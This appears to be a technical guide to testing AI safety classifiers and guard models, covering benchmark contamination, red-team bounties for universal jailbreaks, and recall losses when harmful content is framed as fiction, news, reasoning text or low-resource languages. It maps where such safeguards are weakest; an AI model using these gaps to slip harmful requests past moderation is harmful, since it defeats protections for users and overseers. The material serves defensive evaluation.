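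Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B has the smallest gap, but it scores low on both sets. Flipping a coin for each prompt would score about 50% on both and have no gap. On the new prompts, Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B scored 49.7% and Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B scored 46.9%, with a margin of error of about 8 points. But the 3.2-5B model handled only 65.7% of harmless prompts correctly, compared with 88.0% for the 3.3-8B model. A buyer who chose the model with the smaller gap would therefore get many more errors on harmless text for no clear gain on new harmful text.

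Some of those errors are replies with no verdict. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B flagged 49.9% of all harmful prompts and labelled 12.5% safe, which leaves about 38% without a usable answer. In 11.1% of its replies, it answered the prompt like a chatbot instead of labelling it. Blocking every prompt the model doesn't clearly label "safe" would raise recall to 87.5%, but would also block 34% of harmless prompts. Buyers should decide how to treat missing verdicts before the test, and report how many there were.

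Qwen3Guard-8B may have failed on the new prompts because they were new or because they were hard. Young says that the public prompts tend to be openly harmful, while the new ones can only be recognised from context. The type of prompt matters a lot even within the public sets. Across all ten models, the error rate was between 9% and 28% on the categories of JailbreakBench, but 55% and 57% on two older jailbreak collections. Novelty can't explain that difference, because all of those prompts were public. On the five new categories that Young reports separately, the error rate was between 77% and 97%.

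The labels are also open to dispute. Young's annotators agreed closely with each other, but one of the printed examples asks what security mechanisms protect against social engineering, which many policies would allow. Another ten prompts are deliberately borderline. A guard model whose policy permits such questions would be marked wrong for applying that policy correctly. Young also acknowledges that the study cannot prove contamination.

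### Guard models and prompted judges in BELLS

BELLS, a benchmark from the French research centre CeSIA, sorts prompts separately by how harmful the request is (harmless, borderline or harmful) and by whether it is plain or inside a jailbreak. Young's new prompts combine these two properties. BELLS has 990 plain prompts, 330 at each level of harm, and more than 5,000 jailbreak versions. In *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) used it to test specialised products and six general models given a short instruction to label each prompt harmful or benign.

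| System | Kind | Recall, plain | Recall, jailbreaks | False positive rate, plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Judge | 86.6% | 86.8% | 1.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Judge | 78.6% | 89.6% | 6.2% |
| Mistral Large | Judge | 87.0% | 64.4% | 10.6% |
| NeMo | GPT-3.5 with a long instruction | 86.2% | 79.5% | 18.9% |
| Lakera Guard | Specialised | 66.5% | 77.8% | 10.1% |
| LangKit | Specialised | 23.6% | 54.9% | 6.3% |
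| Prompt Guard | Specialised | 4.9% | 54.5% | 0.6% |
| LLM Guard | Specialised | 0.2% | 79.9% | 0.0% |

(The paper's summary table appears to have its two recall columns swapped. The order here agrees with its results for each type of harm.)

Mariaccia and colleagues also combine these numbers into one score:

BELLS score = ¼ · recall on jailbreaks + ¼ · recall on plain prompts + ½ · (1 − false positive rate)

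LLM Guard scores 0.70 on this scale even though it missed nearly every plain harmful request. A classifier that never flagged anything would score 0.50. The separate columns are much more useful to a buyer than the total.

The score also leaves out harmless requests inside jailbreaks, which show whether a classifier responds to the harm or just to the format. The team's blog post *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* reports that some products flag anything in a jailbreak template, even a request for a hot chocolate recipe. This is the shortcut learning described earlier, and it would raise a classifier's score on a test set without harmless jailbreaks.

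The team concluded that general ability matters more than specialised training, but the comparison was uneven. LLM Guard and Prompt Guard had near-zero recall on plain requests largely because they are built to detect jailbreaks and injections. GPT-4 helped label the data, which may have favoured it slightly. The one-line instruction also leaves each judge to define harm. On harmful requests for expert advice, GPT-4 flagged 30% and Meta's Llama Guard 4 flagged 47%, although GPT-4 usually flagged more.

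*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), a later version of the benchmark, reached a different conclusion. It tested 33 systems and ran most of the specialised ones only on the task they were built for. On plain requests, Qwen3Guard-8B had a recall of 94.9% and flagged none of 300 harmless prompts. The best judge, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, had a recall of 93.5%, not significantly different. Judges were better at telling harmless jailbreaks from harmful ones. The median judge flagged 14.2% of the harmless ones, compared with 50.4% for the median specialised detector. On prompt injections, the specialised detector PIGuard caught 92.1% with a false positive rate of 0.3%, and no judge caught more than 69.2%. The judges were asked about harm, with no mention of injections, so a better instruction might narrow that gap.

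*BELLS-O* also provides evidence on how classifiers handle new prompts. Its plain harmful prompts include 300 that the team wrote by hand and 420 from public datasets, all chosen to be clearly harmful. All 24 systems tested on them had lower recall on the hand-written prompts than on the public ones.

| System | Kind | Recall, public prompts | Recall, hand-written prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | Guard model | 97.9% | 91.0% |
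| WildGuard | Guard model | 96.7% | 85.0% |
| Llama Guard 4 | Guard model | 80.6% | 52.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Judge | 98.0% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | Judge | 93.5% | 81.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Judge | 79.0% | 56.7% |

The median drop was 11.7 points for the 15 specialised guard models and 9.1 points for the nine general models used as judges. Developers don't fine-tune general models to label these benchmarks, though the prompts may have been in their general training data. If contamination of the guard models' training data were the main cause, their drop should be much larger than the judges'. Most of the drop probably comes from the hand-written prompts being harder.

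This makes contamination a weaker explanation for Young's result too. Qwen3Guard-8B caught 91.0% of *BELLS-O*'s hand-written prompts but only 29% to 36% of Young's new ones. Some of the difference could come from the model's middle label, "controversial", which Waibl and colleagues count as harmful. Counting it as harmless would lower the model's overall recall in *BELLS-O* from 94.9% to 82.3%, still far above its recall on Young's prompts. Novelty alone evidently doesn't make this model fail, so how Young's prompts present the harm, or how Young labelled them, seems a more likely cause.

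### Writing matched fresh prompts

Neither study matched its new prompts to its old ones. A buyer who wants to separate novelty from difficulty can do so in five steps:

1. Draw perhaps 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts at random from the public benchmark.
2. For each one, write a new prompt with the same type of harm (or none), genre, length and openness about its purpose, but a different scenario. Rewording the old prompt is not enough, because a classifier that has memorised the original may recognise a paraphrase.
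3. Give both prompts to a second person who doesn't know which is new. This person labels them under the buyer's own policy and rates how obvious the harm is. Replace any pair whose ratings differ.
4. Search public datasets for text that overlaps with the new prompts. *CoEval* (2026) describes such a check on 400 generated test items, which shared no 13-word sequence with 491 items from public benchmarks. This finds only copies, so the buyer should also search for prompts with a similar meaning.
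5. Run the classifier on both sets at the threshold planned for use, along with at least one general model as a reference.

Suppose that in 200 harmful pairs, the classifier catches both prompts in 150 pairs, only the old one in 26, only the new one in 10, and neither in 14. Its recall is 88% on the old prompts and 80% on the new. The gap is (26 − 10) / 200, or 8 points, and comes entirely from the 36 pairs in which the classifier catches only one prompt.

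Some difference in difficulty usually survives the matching, and the reference model helps to remove it:

effect of novelty = (classifier's recall on old − its recall on new) − (reference's recall on old − its recall on new)

If the reference falls from 90% to 86%, the estimate is 8 − 4 = 4 points. The best reference is a model finished before the benchmark came out, because one trained on the old prompts will make the effect look too small.

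The same pairs can measure how much a harder form lowers recall. The writer rewrites each new prompt in a harder form, such as a long formal report, while keeping the request the same. Both versions are new, so any drop in recall between them is due to the form. Harmless prompts need to be paired in the same way. Young's test had only ten new harmless prompts, so it gave almost no information about false positives on new text.

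Using a language model to write the prompts saves work but can bias the result. In an early run of *BELLS-O*, a small Mistral model came first by a wide margin, with a recall of about 97%. A related model had written the synthetic prompts, which made up about a third of the harmful prompts. After Waibl and colleagues had an unrelated model paraphrase them, the Mistral model's recall fell to 94%, and no other system's score changed materially. Using a related model to select prompts may also bias the result. Claude Haiku 4.5 helped choose which synthetic prompts to keep, and the two Claude judges' recall was 12 and 20 points higher on the synthetic prompts than on the others. It is safest not to use relatives of the tested classifiers to write or select prompts.

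Mariaccia and colleagues kept most of the first BELLS dataset private to prevent gaming. A buyer who tests a vendor's hosted classifier reveals the prompts to the vendor, so the buyer's next comparison should use at least some new ones.

### What to ask of a red team

A test set covers only the weaknesses its writers thought of. A red team can find others, but a team asked to "try to break it" tends to produce many examples of attacks it already knows. It is better to ask the team for two separate pieces of work.

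To ensure coverage, the buyer lists the slices that matter, such as each type of harm, language, genre and input length, and sets a minimum number of attempts for each. If the testers then report no failures for a slice, the buyer knows that they tested it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) shows why this is necessary. On the same model, the institute's experts needed five hours to develop a universal jailbreak (one that works across many requests) for biological misuse, but ten minutes for another kind of request. Protection was uneven even within a single type of misuse, and some harmful requests got answers without any jailbreak. A team that tested only well-defended biology requests would have formed a much better impression of that model.

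Testers don't need to be skilled attackers to find gaps of this kind. Waibl and colleagues list 30 cases in which a system's recall on one type of harm was at least 20 points below its own average. OpenAI's free moderation classifier caught 74.1% of plain harmful prompts overall but 38.0% of those about scams and manipulation. Each type had about 100 prompts, so some of the smaller gaps may be due to chance.

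Second, the team searches without the list and follows up anything odd. It should look for false alarms as well as misses. OpenAI tests GPT-6 Astra on difficult requests from real use and from human red teams, and measures both unsafe answers and needless refusals.

For both kinds of test, the team should record failed attempts, the hours spent, and the exact version and threshold of the classifier. Anthropic's first public test of its Constitutional Classifiers shows how much the threshold matters. Anthropic trains these classifiers on synthetic examples generated from written rules. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), participants in a paid bounty programme spent an estimated 4,720 hours looking for a universal jailbreak that would get the model to answer ten test questions about weapons, but found none. However, the version they tested would have refused about 44% of the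 traffic on Claude.ai. The result is evidence that the method can work, but it is only weak evidence about a version set to refuse few enough requests to be usable.

Later tests used more practical thresholds. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) counted how often red-teamers found a serious weakness, defined as an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions.

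| Anthropic system | Red-team queries | Serious weaknesses | Per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and reply | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 |
| One classifier that reads the reply together with the prompt | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 |
| The same approach as a two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 |

Dividing the number of serious weaknesses by the number of queries allows a comparison between tests of different sizes, but the counts are small. At the first system's rate, testers would find about four serious weaknesses in 226,000 queries. Even if the second system were no better, they would find two or fewer by chance about one time in five. A final version that adds activation probes flagged 0.05% of real traffic, and in more than 1,700 hours of testing nobody found an attack that drew detailed answers to all eight questions.

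The outcome also depends on who searches for attacks, so a failed search shows only that those people did not break the classifier in the time they had. No participant in the bounty programme found an attack that worked fully on all eight questions against the cascade. However, Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools.

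A buyer worried about unfamiliar text needs testers who write that kind of text. Depending on the product, these could be native speakers, nurses, chemists, novelists or engineers who run agents, along with one or two experienced testers and someone who knows the policy well enough to settle labels. Specialists can find things that a developer's own tests miss. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release with its own benign, dual-use and high-risk biology prompts. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the model refused 66% of the high-risk prompts and answered 99% of the safe ones, while the best systems refuse over 90% of the high-risk ones. OpenAI's monitors caught 94.8% on the company's own biology test. Both results can be correct, because the two tests use different prompts and may differ on what counts as harmful, but a buyer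 who saw only OpenAI's figure would probably be too confident.

Developers combine human testers with automated search. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used expert and external testers and spent over 700,000 GPU hours looking for universal jailbreaks. Few buyers could afford that, but a general model can cheaply draft hundreds of variants for people to check. Testing can also continue after release. The AI Security Institute began testing OpenAI's biology safeguards in May 2025 in an ongoing collaboration not tied to any one launch. Its work with OpenAI and Anthropic has revealed dozens of vulnerabilities, including new ways to create universal jailbreaks. These results describe whole systems, in which the model's own refusals also stop some requests, so they don't measure a classifier's recall.

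### Turning a finding into a permanent test

Each red team finding is a single input that the classifier got wrong. Developers typically reproduce the error, fix it and test again, as OpenAI does with reported jailbreaks. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also ran regression tests, which repeat old tests on a new version, using jailbreaks from earlier testing periods.

The original input alone makes a weak test, because a developer can add it to the training data without fixing the underlying weakness. The tester should first find out what caused the error by changing one property of the input at a time. Suppose the classifier missed a harmful request in a set of meeting minutes. If it catches the same request as a plain question but misses a different harmful request in minutes, the format is the likely cause.

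The tester then writes a few dozen new prompts with the same property, covering different types of harm, and writes a harmless counterpart for each. Half can go to whoever repairs the classifier. The tester withholds the other half and uses it to test every later version, reporting recall and false positive rate separately from the main test set's results. Because these prompts target a known weakness, including them in the main test set would make overall recall look worse than it is.

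The harmless counterparts are as important as the harmful prompts because they are needed to measure false alarms. On a permanent test made only of harmful prompts, Anthropic's June 2026 retraining of Fable 5's classifier would have looked like a pure improvement, even though it caused more false alarms on coding work.

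## Testing unfamiliar genres and styles of writing

A developer can test a classifier on genres such as meeting minutes, novels, news reports and legal filings without waiting for a red team to find a failure. A new genre changes the vocabulary and usually the length of the text. It can also change who "I" refers to, which is normally the user in a chat message but may be a fictional murderer in a story.

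The correct label can depend on what the writer is doing with harmful words. This invented threat shows how:

| Text | What the writer does with the threat | Usual label |
|---|---|---|
| A message to a neighbour: "I'm going to burn your house down" | Uses it | Harmful |
| A witness statement that repeats those words | Quotes it | Harmless |
| An article about a man who threatened his neighbour | Reports it | Harmless |
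| A novel in which a character says those words | Imagines it | Harmless under most policies |

Working instructions for making a weapon are still harmful when a character in a novel recites them, because a reader can follow them. A classifier that treats all fiction as harmless will miss these instructions, and one that ignores genre will flag a harmless witness statement.

### Quoted words and distrusted genres

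Someone who quotes a phrase to criticise it is mentioning the words, not using them. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models recognise this distinction, using posts that contained hate speech or misinformation, each paired with a reply arguing against it. The replies often repeat part of the post, sharing 3.4 consecutive words with it on average. Google's Perspective tool, set to detect toxicity, wrongly flagged 20% of the replies to hateful posts, and GPT-4 wrongly flagged 9%. GPT-4 was also asked separately whether each reply used or only mentioned the harmful words. Across both kinds of post, it wrongly flagged 4.5% of replies when it had answered that question correctly and 15.8% when it had not. Explaining the distinction in the prompt reduced the errors.

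Those models are now old, but newer ones make the same kind of mistake. *GLiGuard* (2026) reports in its error analysis that a recent guard model sometimes mistakes mentioning a sensitive subject for endorsing harm, although some of the benchmark's "harmless" labels are debatable. In *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026), models blocked requests that mentioned harmful procedures even though the written criterion allowed those requests. Both papers give examples of this error but don't report how often it occurs.

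Some genres of writing attract false alarms across the whole genre. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) describes an earlier audit in which OpenAI's moderation system flagged a substantial share of television synopses, and did so more often for some types of show than others. A synopsis of a crime drama has to mention crimes, so it is hard to tell whether the subject or the form caused the flags.

Lai (2026), in *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?*, tried to separate the effect of subject from the effect of style. The study tested fake-news detection, but the same method can be used to test safety classifiers. DeepSeek-V3.2's rate of wrongly calling genuine stories fake was 10.1 points higher for entertainment than for hard news, and GPT-5.2's was 8.8 points higher. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash showed no comparable gap. When Lai rewrote entertainment stories in a hard-news style,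 the verdicts changed only a little and in no consistent direction. The models seem to have responded mainly to the subject, perhaps because they treated claims about private lives as unverifiable. Telling DeepSeek that it was an entertainment fact-checker halved its false positives with no detectable loss of recall, but the same instruction barely helped GPT-5.2.

### The same content as a list, a news item or a story

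In *Know Thy Judge* (2025), Eiras, Zemour and colleagues isolated the effect of form by having a language model rewrite 50 harmful and 50 harmless model replies, each as a bulleted list, a news item and a story. Human annotators labelled the rewrites without seeing the original labels, and their labels matched the originals at least 99% of the time.

| Guard model | Recall, original | Recall, list | Recall, news | Recall, story | False positive rate, original | False positive rate, story |
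|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench's classifier | 88% | 86% | 76% | 64% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 50% | 52% | 48% | 30% | 10% | 4% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 96% | 98% | 96% | 98% | 12% | 18% |
| WildGuard | 98% | 98% | 98% | 88% | 12% | 6% |

Three of the four models missed more harmful replies in story form. They also flagged fewer harmless stories, which suggests the story form lowered their scores in general. A lower threshold for fiction might recover some of the lost recall. Llama Guard 3 flagged more harmless stories, so lowering its threshold would make it worse.

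Other evidence on fiction is thinner. In *Kahaani* (2024), which describes a storytelling system for children, six general models judged whether stories were suitable. GPT-4o wrongly passed 9% of the unsuitable stories from Project Gutenberg, a library of old books, and Gemma-2-27b passed 42%. On AI-written stories the figures were 0% and 12.5%, but there may have been only about eight unsuitable ones, since every rate reported for these stories is a multiple of 12.5%. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026) includes examples of violent role-play that stayed visible in the game platform's moderated chat, such as a scene in which one player's character forces another to jump off a roof, but it doesn't show how often moderation misses such messages.

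More playful styles can produce false alarms. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) tested six guard models on replies rewritten as Shakespearean English, legalese, melodrama and pirate talk. Among replies that a model had confidently rated safe, ordinary rewording pushed at least one version across the threshold in under 1% of cases for every model, compared with between 6% and 49% for the four unusual styles. These percentages are higher than false positive rates would be, because a reply counts if even one of its versions changes the verdict. Among replies confidently rated unsafe, verdicts were unstable under both kinds of rewriting. Four models were less stable under the unusual styles than under ordinary rewording, and two were more stable.

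Some of these changes may be correct, because the rewording may have changed a reply's meaning. A small language model checked whether the meaning had survived, but in a validation test at the standard cutoff, only 64% of the pairs it accepted were true paraphrases. One published pair turns "Don't let anyone in" into "Prevent any unauthorized access", which is a more innocent instruction. Pinneri and Louizos also trained the models to give all versions of a reply the same score. This made unsafe verdicts more consistent in the unusual styles, but Llama Guard 3 8B and Granite Guardian 8B became less consistent on replies they had confidently rated safe.

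### A self-harm detector moves from Reddit to chatbot logs

Zhang and Ren (2025), in *Challenges and Remedies of Domain-Specific Classifiers as LLM Guardrails*, applied a detector trained on one genre to another. They built a small classifier from 40,000 Reddit posts, using posts from a suicide support forum as examples of self-harm and posts from a forum for teenagers as harmless examples. It did very well on Reddit posts held out at random. They then tried it on 20,000 records from an internal log of prompts and model replies, keeping only records on which all five annotators agreed.

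| | Reddit posts | Same posts, reworded by a model | Log records | Log records, after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 96.0% | 69.9% | 36.0% | 93.3% |
| False positive rate | 1.8% | 1.9% | 0.37% | 0.09% |
| Precision | 98.1% | 97.3% | 30.2% | 82.2% |

The rates imply that 89 of the 20,000 log records involved self-harm. The detector caught 32 of them and raised 74 false alarms, so about seven in ten of its flags were wrong. Zhang and Ren call such detectors almost unusable because of false refusals. This detector's accuracy was 99.35%, but one that never flagged anything would have scored 99.56%.

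The precision is low mostly because self-harm is rare in the log. Even if the detector had kept its recall and false positive rate from Reddit, its precision on the log would have been only 19%. The fall in recall from 96% to 36% is better evidence that the detector failed on the new genre.

Zhang and Ren suspected two causes: machine-written text differs from human text, and people discuss far more subjects with a chatbot than the two forums cover. To test the first, they had a language model reword the Reddit test posts. Recall fell by 26 points, and the false positive rate hardly changed. To check that the meaning had survived, they compared numerical representations of the two versions, and over 98% of pairs scored above 0.8 out of 1 for similarity. But in one published pair, which scores 0.91, the rewording drops the writer's statement that they feel alone, and the detector missed the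 reworded version. Some of the 26-point drop may therefore come from lost content.

To fix the detector, the researchers ran it on log records, had people check what it flagged, and added some of the false alarms to the training data as a third class called "neutral". The retrained detector caught 83 of the 89 self-harm records with 18 false alarms, and its recall on Reddit posts rose slightly to 96.9%. A simpler version, trained with the false alarms in place of the teenagers' posts, caught 85 but raised 28 false alarms.

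These results may overstate how well the repair works. Zhang and Ren do not say whether they kept the log records used for the repair separate from those used for the test. The rise in recall is also hard to explain, because every record they added was harmless. A developer who copies this repair should test it on log records collected after the repair.

The detector's original training data had no machine-written text. Some developers now build detectors specifically for such text. ROOST's *Mila's Suicide Prevention Guardrail* presents a small suicide-risk model trained for AI replies, on the grounds that general safety models are not always well suited to their language.

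### The reasoning text of AI models

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Some products show this text to users, and some monitors check it for misbehaviour. Most guard models were trained on prompts and finished answers. Reasoning is much longer than these and contains tentative ideas and contradictions. It may also describe a harmful method in the middle and end with a refusal.

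In *ReasoningShield*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) had three safety experts label 800 answers and 800 reasoning texts, about half of them unsafe. They report that all six moderation tools had lower F1 scores on reasoning than on answers for each of three models, by 0.2 to 35.2 points. On text from Grok-3, for example, Llama Guard 4 had an F1 of 44.7% for answers and 29.3% for reasoning.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, ran a larger test with newer guard models. They collected 1,993 prompts in English and Chinese and had four models respond, which gave 5,000 sets of prompt, reasoning and final answer. The table shows F1 for some of the 18 guard models. The last row is calculated from the share of unsafe items in each column (57%, 46% and 45%).

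| Guard model | Prompt | Reasoning | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 88.3% | 84.3% | 86.1% |
| PolyGuard-8B | 91.2% | 82.6% | 84.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 87.0% | 79.6% | 81.4% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 88.4% | 75.7% | 83.6% |
| WildGuard | 86.4% | 59.6% | 69.9% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 66.5% | 50.7% | 62.9% |
| Average of all 18 | 75.8% | 66.3% | 70.5% |
| Flagging everything | 73% | 63% | 62% |

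A higher share of the prompts than of the reasoning texts are unsafe, which raises F1 on prompts and makes the gap between the two look larger than it is. Comparing reasoning with final answers is fairer because the share of unsafe texts is nearly the same in both. The average F1 gap between them is 4.2 points, but it is much larger for Llama Guard 4 and WildGuard. Even YuFeng-XGuard-8B, the best model on reasoning, missed 14% of unsafe reasoning texts and flagged 16% of safe ones.

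The labels in *TRACE* come mostly from a majority vote of three AI models, which could favour guard models that make similar judgements. But Li and colleagues used human labels and also found that reasoning was harder to classify, so the labelling method probably doesn't fully explain the result.

*TRACE* also reports a case in which gpt-oss-safeguard-20b failed on fiction. The classifier rated an unsafe prompt, the reasoning and the final answer as safe because it treated the comic story around the sexual content as a sign that the text was harmless.

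Training on reasoning text seems to help a lot. Li and colleagues trained a small guard model on 7,000 examples, and it reached an F1 of 91.8% on 2,200 human-labelled test examples. It probably outperformed other guard models partly because it had learned the specific definition of harm used for those labels. Four of the eight models that wrote the test reasoning had also written the training examples.

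### A paired test across genres

A developer can adapt the method that Eiras and colleagues used to any genre the product is likely to receive:

1. Choose 50 harmful and 50 harmless contents. The harmless ones should cover the same subjects, and some should quote or report harmful words. For each harmful item, note exactly what makes it harmful. Contents such as usable instructions work best, because a threat or an insult may stop being harmful inside a story.
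2. Write each content as a plain chat message and then in each genre, such as a story, a news report, an academic abstract and a business memo. Keep the lengths similar, or add a longer plain version to show how much length matters. Language models can draft the versions, but they may soften the harmful ones.
3. Ask two people who haven't seen the original labels to label every version under the policy. Then ask them to compare each version with the plain one and confirm that nothing important has gone missing. Rewrite or drop any pair that fails either check.
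4. Run the classifier on everything at the threshold planned for release.
5. For each genre, count the pairs in which the classifier flagged both versions, only the plain one, only the new one, or neither. Keep harmful and harmless pairs separate.

The following numbers are invented. The classifier flags 45 of the 50 harmful messages in plain form and 3 of the 50 harmless ones.

| Pairs | Both flagged | Only plain flagged | Only new genre flagged | Neither flagged | Share flagged, plain to new genre | p |
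|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, story | 33 | 12 | 1 | 4 | 90% to 68% | 0.003 |
| Harmful, news report | 43 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 90% to 88% | 1 |
| Harmless, story | 2 | 1 | 2 | 45 | 6% to 8% | 1 |
| Harmless, news report | 2 | 1 | 9 | 38 | 6% to 22% | 0.02 |

As with matched old and new prompts, only the pairs with different verdicts matter. If genre made no difference, each of those pairs would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The exact McNemar test calculates how often chance alone would give a split at least as uneven as the one observed:

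p = 2 · [ C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,m) ] / 2ⁿ

Here *n* is the number of pairs with different verdicts, *m* is the smaller of the two counts, and C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose *k* pairs from *n*. If the two counts are equal, p is 1. For harmful stories, *n* is 13 and *m* is 1, so p = 2 · (1 + 13) / 8,192, or about 0.003.

*Style Over Substance* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses this test to compare safety judges' verdicts on different presentations of the same reply, and adds two precautions. One is to correct for making several comparisons, since a developer who checks enough genres will eventually find a "significant" difference by chance. For the four comparisons in this example, the paper's method, Holm's correction, requires the smallest p-value to be at most 0.0125 and the next at most 0.0167. The difference in missed stories meets its threshold. The difference in false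 alarms on news reports narrowly fails to, so the developer should repeat that comparison with new pairs before changing anything.

The other precaution is to run the judge several times on the same text. Zhou and colleagues found that the judges they tested this way gave inconsistent verdicts on 0.5% to 4.8% of the original replies, even at the setting meant to minimise randomness. A genre effect of about that size could be noise in the judge.

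Fifty pairs are only enough to find large failures. If five verdicts change in one direction and none in the other, p is 0.06 even before any correction. WildGuard's 10-point drop in recall on stories was a net change of five replies, so it could be due to chance. A genre that shows no clear difference on 50 pairs may still have a 10-point gap.

Rewritten texts only imitate a genre and are usually short, so the developer should also run the classifier on a few hundred real, harmless texts from each genre, such as published stories, news articles and company memos. This gives a false positive rate for text that people wrote.

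## Testing other languages, mixed languages and local subjects

The paired test for genres also works for languages, with a translation in place of the rewrite. A failure can have several causes, and each needs its own comparison. If a classifier misses a harmful prompt translated into Burmese, it may be less accurate in Burmese generally, the translator may have lost the harmful part, or the prompt may concern a local custom missing from the training data. People also mix languages within a message, which researchers call code-switching, and a classifier that works on each language alone may fail on the mixture.

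| Possible cause | Compare | Keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier reads the language poorly | English prompts with carefully checked translations | Subject and request |
| The translation is bad | Raw machine translations with versions that a native speaker has corrected | Prompt and language |
| The subject is local | Prompts on general subjects with prompts on local ones, all in English | Language, share of harmful items, openness of intent |
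| The text mixes languages | Each prompt in either language alone with a mixed version | Subject and request |

The repairs differ too. More Burmese training data won't help if the test prompts are mistranslated.

### The same prompts in another language

*SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 safety classifiers and general models on prompts in English and seven Southeast Asian languages. One part of the benchmark changes only the language. For this part, native speakers edited machine translations of 600 prompts from three English safety datasets. The table gives recall and then the false positive rate for six of the systems. Recall is calculated from the published F1 scores and false positive rates.

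| System | English | Malay | Tamil | Burmese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 79%, 12% | 70%, 13% | 69%, 11% | 57%, 11% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 70%, 9% | 57%, 14% | 76%, 45% | 65%, 36% |
| PolyGuard-Qwen 8B | 93%, 34% | 91%, 36% | 70%, 32% | 77%, 51% |
| LionGuard 2 | 91%, 46% | 83%, 45% | 43%, 38% | 15%, 14% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 54%, 5% | 35%, 5% | 12%, 1% | 0%, 0% |
| Gemma-3 27B, a prompted judge | 97%, 44% | 96%, 54% | 96%, 63% | 97%, 71% |

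Two classifiers can fail in opposite ways on the same language. In Burmese, OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged nothing, while Gemma-3 caught as many harmful prompts as in English but also flagged 71% of the harmless ones. Llama Guard 4 had higher recall in Tamil than in English, but its false positive rate also rose, from 9% to 45%.

*AFRIGUARD* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison for ten African languages, including Swahili, Hausa, Amharic and Wolof. Its test set has about 250 local scenarios per language, each with two safe and two unsafe prompts, in English and in the African language. The subject is local in both versions, so the comparison still isolates the effect of language.

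Nearly half of the guard models had a weighted F1 of 53.1% or less in the African languages. Weighted F1 is the average of the F1 for harmful items and the F1 for harmless ones, weighted by the number of each. Since about half the prompts are harmful, a coin flip would score around 50%. The Llama Guard models and WildGuard mostly missed harmful prompts, while the other guard models tended to flag harmless ones. Commercial general models did much better, although DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored about 15 points lower in the African languages than in English.

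A commercial model can still fail as a judge by giving no verdict. Azime and colleagues used three commercial models to judge other models' replies and counted how often the request failed or the provider blocked it. For unsafe prompts, Gemini 3.8 Flash gave no verdict 5% of the time in English and 36% of the time in the African languages. The figures were 63% and 71% for Claude Fable 5, and about 0.1% in both cases for GPT-5.6 Sol. A developer who tested a Gemini judge only in English would underestimate how often it gives no verdict in the African languages.

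The African-language prompts that Azime and colleagues call "native" began as English text written by Grok 3. Google's translation service translated them, and native speakers corrected the result. The test is therefore better evidence of how classifiers handle well-formed Hausa or Wolof than of how they handle the phrasing people in Kano or Dakar use.

### Local subjects, in English and in translation

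Tasawong and colleagues added two sets of prompts about Southeast Asian life to test local knowledge. For the first set, native speakers wrote a safe and a harmful prompt about the same local subject, such as a festival or a landmark, in English and in their own language. For the second, the team listed things people in each country should not do and turned them into requests for articles, posts or instructions. One is a request for a newsletter saying that people in Myanmar may touch Buddhist monks without permission.

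The main measure is AUPRC, the area under the curve that plots precision against recall at different thresholds. This area is roughly the average precision across all levels of recall. A perfect classifier scores 100, while random guessing scores the percentage of test items that are harmful. AUPRC therefore depends on how common harmful items are, unlike AUC.

Classifiers scored an average of 36.4 points lower on the "things not to do" prompts than on the general prompts in English, and 36.2 points lower in the Southeast Asian languages. Changing the language lowered scores by only 5 to 6 points. On these figures, an unfamiliar culture is a far bigger problem than an unfamiliar language, and testing in English alone would be enough to find the cultural problem.

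However, most of the 36 points come from how the test handles disputed prompts. Four annotators labelled each "things not to do" prompt as safe, sensitive or harmful, and a prompt without a clear majority became "sensitive". They disagreed, for example, about criticism of Thailand's royal family. About 52% of the prompts were classed as sensitive, and the main results count them all as harmless. The share of harmful prompts therefore falls from 58% in the general set to 22% here, and a classifier that guessed at random would also lose 36 points.

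Tasawong and colleagues also report results without the sensitive prompts, and these look very different.

| AUPRC | General, English | General, SE Asian | Local, English | Local, English, no sensitive prompts | Local, SE Asian, no sensitive prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 93.9 | 90.4 | 56.7 | 89.9 | 78.4 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 92.6 | 84.6 | 46.0 | 75.5 | 61.2 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen 8B | 92.2 | 85.2 | 53.8 | 89.1 | 72.4 |
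| Gemma-3 27B | 89.3 | 87.5 | 65.8 | 88.9 | 87.3 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 88.0 | 78.3 | 45.5 | 76.5 | 65.7 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 80.0 | 74.5 | 37.6 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| Google Model Armor | 79.1 | 72.5 | 40.1 | 66.6 | 57.0 |
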